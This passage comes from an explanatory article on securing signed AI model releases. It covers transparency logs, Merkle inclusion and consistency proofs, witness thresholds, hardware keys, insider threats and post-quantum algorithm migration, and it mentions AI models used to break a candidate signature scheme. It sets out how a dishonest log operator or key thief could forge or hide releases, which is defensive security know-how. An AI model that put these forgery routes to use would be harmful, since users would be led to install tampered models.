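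Recovery works differently with Sigstore's keyless method because there is no long-lived key to revoke. Attackers signed the malicious TanStack packages by getting their own code into the release process, according to SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for recording how software is built. The code read a login token from the machine's memory and used it to obtain a signing certificate.

Such a certificate expires soon after use, so revoking it later would achieve little. After an attack like this, a lab has to publish either a list of the false signatures or the period when the attacker had control, and users' software has to reject any signature on that list or from that period.

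### How a transparency log works

A transparency log can tell lab B what the thief has signed. Its operator puts the entries in a Merkle tree, so that anyone can check the log without downloading all of it. Suppose there are eight entries, with hashes h1 to h8. The operator hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results:

h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4), h56 = H(h5, h6), h78 = H(h7, h8)

h1234 = H(h12, h34), h5678 = H(h56, h78)

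root = H(h1234, h5678)

The operator signs the root together with the number of entries. Changing any entry would change the root.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. If Maya wants to check entry 6, the operator gives her three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. Her software computes h6 from the entry itself and works upwards:

H(h5, h6) = h56

H(h56, h78) = h5678

H(h1234, h5678) = root

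If the result matches the signed root, the entry is in the log. Even in a log with a billion entries, a proof takes about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes with SHA-256.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries, not changed or removed old ones. Suppose Maya saved the root, H(h1234, h56), when the log had six entries. To link that root to the new one, the operator supplies h1234, h56 and h78. Maya's software combines h1234 and h56 to get the old root, then combines all three hashes to get the new root. If the operator had altered entry 3 in the meantime, h1234 would be different, and the operator could not feasibly find hashes that produce both roots.

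### Different histories for different people

These proofs do not stop an operator from keeping two logs. Suppose the operator helps the thief by showing Maya a log that contains the false model's signature and lab B one that doesn't. Maya's inclusion proof is valid, and lab B finds nothing suspicious. Both can also get valid consistency proofs as long as the operator never shows either of them the other's version.

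Maya and lab B would discover the deception if they compared roots. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove the operator has cheated. But users rarely contact a lab to compare roots, so outside witnesses can do it for them. A witness stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Maya's software accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

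Three signatures out of five may not be enough. If one witness is dishonest, the operator can show one version to two honest witnesses and another version to the other two. The dishonest witness signs both, so each version has three signatures. Requiring four signatures prevents this. In general, with n witnesses of whom f are dishonest, a threshold of k signatures prevents two versions if

2k > n + f

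A high threshold also makes it easier for offline or uncooperative witnesses to stop the log. With a threshold of four out of five, two such witnesses can stop it.

Rival labs would make good witnesses. Lab A has little reason to help conceal a forged release attributed to lab B, and it would want lab B to be as honest a witness for its own releases. A witness needs only hashes, so it doesn't have to see a competitor's unreleased model. If the labs share one log, each root covers everybody's entries, so a lab that refuses to sign a root to delay a competitor also withholds its signature from its own entries. As with the keyholders of a shared root, some witnesses should come from other countries and from outside the industry.

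Witnesses check only that everyone sees the same history. They can't tell whether lab B approved an entry in its name.

### Who watches the log

Lab B has to make that check itself. A simple program can read each new entry, pick out those that use lab B's key or identity, and compare them with an internal list of approved releases. A false signature can go unnoticed for about an hour if the program runs hourly, or for months if nobody runs it, even though the entry is public.

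Public records don't guarantee an early warning. InfoQ (2026) reports that TanStack learned of the malicious packages from outside researchers, not from its own alerts, and acknowledged that it needed better monitoring. Outsiders can spot malware or an unusual release time, but only the publisher has a complete list of what it meant to publish.

Sigstore's log lets a company find out when a rogue insider has released a model in the company's name, and respond. Sigstore's claim that the log is meant to stop such releases is too strong, because the insider's signature is already valid when it enters the log.

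Someone who steals a lab's signing key may also avoid the log, because OpenSSF's model-signing format allows signing with a bare key and no log entry. The log helps lab B only if users' software rejects any lab B signature that lacks an inclusion proof.

### Hardware keys and two-person approval

A lab can make theft harder by keeping its release key in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without revealing the private key. An intruder who takes over the connected server can still use the device to sign a false model. But once the lab has removed the intruder, no copy of the key should be in circulation, and a reliable record of the device's signatures will show what it signed during the attack. Keeping a certificate's private key in a source code repository offers neither advantage.

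Sharif's draft combines hardware with a hierarchy of keys. A root key stays in the hardware for years, keys for signing models last for months, and keys for signing answers last for days or weeks. Someone who steals a short-lived key can do less damage, and the lab can replace it without asking users to accept a new root.

Two-person approval protects against a single stolen account or a single dishonest employee. The signing device signs a release only after two authorised people have approved it with their own hardware tokens. If the approvers see only a model's name and version number, malware on the release server can swap the files after they look. Each approver should compute the manifest's hash on a separate machine and approve that hash.

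Two people can still collude, or one can approve whatever a trusted colleague sends. Choosing approvers from different teams reduces both risks. A lab also needs more than two authorised people, or it may be unable to publish an urgent fix when one is on holiday.

### When staff leave or change employer

Suppose Sam leaves lab B for lab A. His name has not changed and nobody has stolen his private key, so he can keep using it. But lab B should revoke the certificate that links the key to his old work address, close his account and remove him from the list of people who can approve releases. Lab A can then certify the same key under his new address. Colleagues who signed the old address on his PGP key should revoke those signatures, but they can keep any signatures on his personal address.

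His old statements remain evidence of what a lab B employee said at the time, if they have trusted timestamps. His last day is the cut-off for new statements. If lab B later learns that someone stole his key three weeks before he left, it has to move the cut-off back.

If Tess signs models through Sigstore with her own email address and then leaves lab B, the lab might give that address to a new employee with the same name. The new employee could then sign models, and users who still accept the address would install them. Signing with the release system's identity avoids this, as long as lab B removes access for people who no longer need it.

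The lab may not know that it needs to revoke an employee's credentials. Someone planning to leave can copy files or sign a statement while their credentials are still valid, and even a short-lived certificate will keep renewing until the lab closes the account.

### Insiders who pass every identity check

Identity checks can't detect a dishonest employee who uses their real name and their own account. Unlike the North Korean workers hired under false names, this employee can show a genuine passport that matches the name they gave.

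A criminal case involving OpenAI illustrates the problem, although the allegations are contested. In October 2026 the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* announced that prosecutors had charged an engineer employed there with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. According to the criminal complaint, as reported in AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, staff found a recorder in the room on 30 September, plugged into the back of a television and wrapped in toilet paper. Cameras had recorded the engineer near the room about six times that month, according to the complaint, although he had no authority to use it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera filmed him checking behind the television.

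The engineer has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) describes a filing of 23 November in which prosecutors said they had found on his computer dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI, and that he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. His lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to that government and has cooperated with investigators. Earlier that month, the judge had questioned whether he should stay in custody unless the government disclosed evidence for a more serious charge.

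OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, so the case isn't an example of a forged release. But he had worked there since July 2025, and an outsider who checked his employment before OpenAI fired him on the day of his arrest would have received a correct confirmation, whether or not he was guilty.

A lab can limit what insiders can do by giving each person only the access their work requires. In the OpenAI case, investigators had reason to look at the engineer's movements partly because he was not supposed to be near that room. For releases, no one person should write the code, approve the signatures and watch the log. A dishonest engineer who can both sign a model and delete the alert about it is unlikely to be caught.

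### When an algorithm weakens

Someone who breaks a signature algorithm may be able to forge signatures from every lab that uses it, whereas a stolen key affects only the lab it belongs to. A lab can't fix a broken algorithm by generating another key of the same kind. The certificates, timestamps and signed log roots that support its releases may also depend on that algorithm.

Breaking the signature algorithm could let an attacker sign anything. A broken hash function may do less damage at first, since an attack like the one on SHA-1 doesn't work on signatures that honest people have already exchanged.

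Old releases can remain verifiable if the lab acts before the algorithm breaks. Lab B obtains a new timestamp, made with a stronger algorithm, that covers the old signature and old timestamp. The new timestamp later proves that the signature existed while forgery was still infeasible. A log also helps, because its Merkle tree depends only on its hash function. If witnesses saved the root before the break, a forger can't add an entry to that earlier history.

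PGP, Sigstore and OpenSSF's model-signing software mostly rely on algorithms that a large quantum computer could break. Many older PGP keys use RSA, while recent versions of GnuPG default to Ed25519, an elliptic-curve algorithm. Sigstore's tools normally use ECDSA, another elliptic-curve algorithm, with the P-256 curve. OpenSSF's software also uses ECDSA when a lab signs with its own key.

At the end of 2025, none of the three used post-quantum signatures by default. OpenPGP's developers had drafted a way to combine an elliptic-curve signature with ML-DSA, a post-quantum standard. Sharif's March 2026 draft specifies ECDSA on P-256 and leaves ML-DSA to a future revision.

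### AI and the post-quantum replacements

The replacements also carry risks. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that in July an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, recovered keys that could forge signatures in HAWK, a candidate for a new US signature standard. It did this for two test keys at a small size, HAWK-256, in a few hours on one server. Another team used GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. The review process caught the problem before any deployed system used HAWK, but a lab that had adopted it early would have had to replace its keys in a hurry.

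On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind ML-DSA and ML-KEM, the corresponding standard for encryption. Both rely on structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), an expert panel, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already impractical. The attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest version of either standard.

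The result matters more for how security grows with size. The attack's advantage grows as each structured part of the lattice gets larger, but ML-DSA keeps those parts at size 256 and adds more of them to increase security. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and says the key question is whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards in use. It advises organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography and to choose the highest security level they can support.

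NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster, starting with high-risk systems. According to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*, the agency will also publish an earlier timetable for retiring quantum-vulnerable algorithms, but it gave no new dates.

US agencies had issued a separate warning the day before. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the algorithms. British officials said these discoveries are separate from Anthropic's published work (IBTimes UK, *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and AI Firms Issue Joint Statement Backing Post-Quantum Encryption*, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell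 whether the signatures on current AI models are affected.

Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's advice in a joint statement. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the company had been briefed on something he called "a big deal", according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. In the statement, the companies commit to supporting the change across the internet, but they don't say when any of them will sign models with new algorithms.

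### How a lab could change algorithms

US government agencies must use post-quantum signatures on their most important systems by the end of 2031, a year after the deadline for encryption, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Encryption is more urgent in one respect, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them once quantum computers can break the encryption, whereas a forger can't use a future quantum computer to deceive someone who checks a model's signature today.

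Hardware is an exception because the keys built into devices to check their own software may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase (NSA, 2026). Remote attestation depends on such keys. A lab that buys servers in 2026 and expects to use them for ten years should ask which algorithm their attestation reports use, because a software update may not be able to change it.

For releases, the safest transition is to sign each manifest with both an old and a new algorithm. CIRG encourages hybrids of this kind, which combine different mathematical foundations. Users' software should require both:

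accept if the ECDSA signature is valid and the ML-DSA signature is valid

A forger has to break both algorithms if the software requires both signatures, but only the weaker one if it accepts either. Removing the ML-DSA signature also leaves the forger with only the other algorithm to break if the software then treats the file as an older release. Lab B therefore has to announce, through a channel users already trust, that every release after a certain date will have both signatures.

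An ECDSA signature on P-256 takes up 64 bytes, and an ML-DSA signature takes up between 2,420 and 4,627. Either size is negligible beside 140 GB of model weights, but the difference matters more in a log with millions of entries. A lab that publishes only a few models a year could also use SLH-DSA, another NIST standard, whose signatures range from about 8,000 to 50,000 bytes. SLH-DSA relies on hash functions instead of the lattice problems that ML-DSA depends on, so better attacks on lattice problems would not weaken it.

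Labs should also expect to change algorithms again. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines crypto agility as the ability to replace algorithms while keeping systems secure and running. A model-signing tool should therefore record which algorithm made each signature and let users retire an old algorithm without installing a new tool. It must accept only the algorithms allowed by the user's own settings. If it relies on the label in the signature file instead, an attacker can forge a signature using an algorithm they have broken and label it accordingly.
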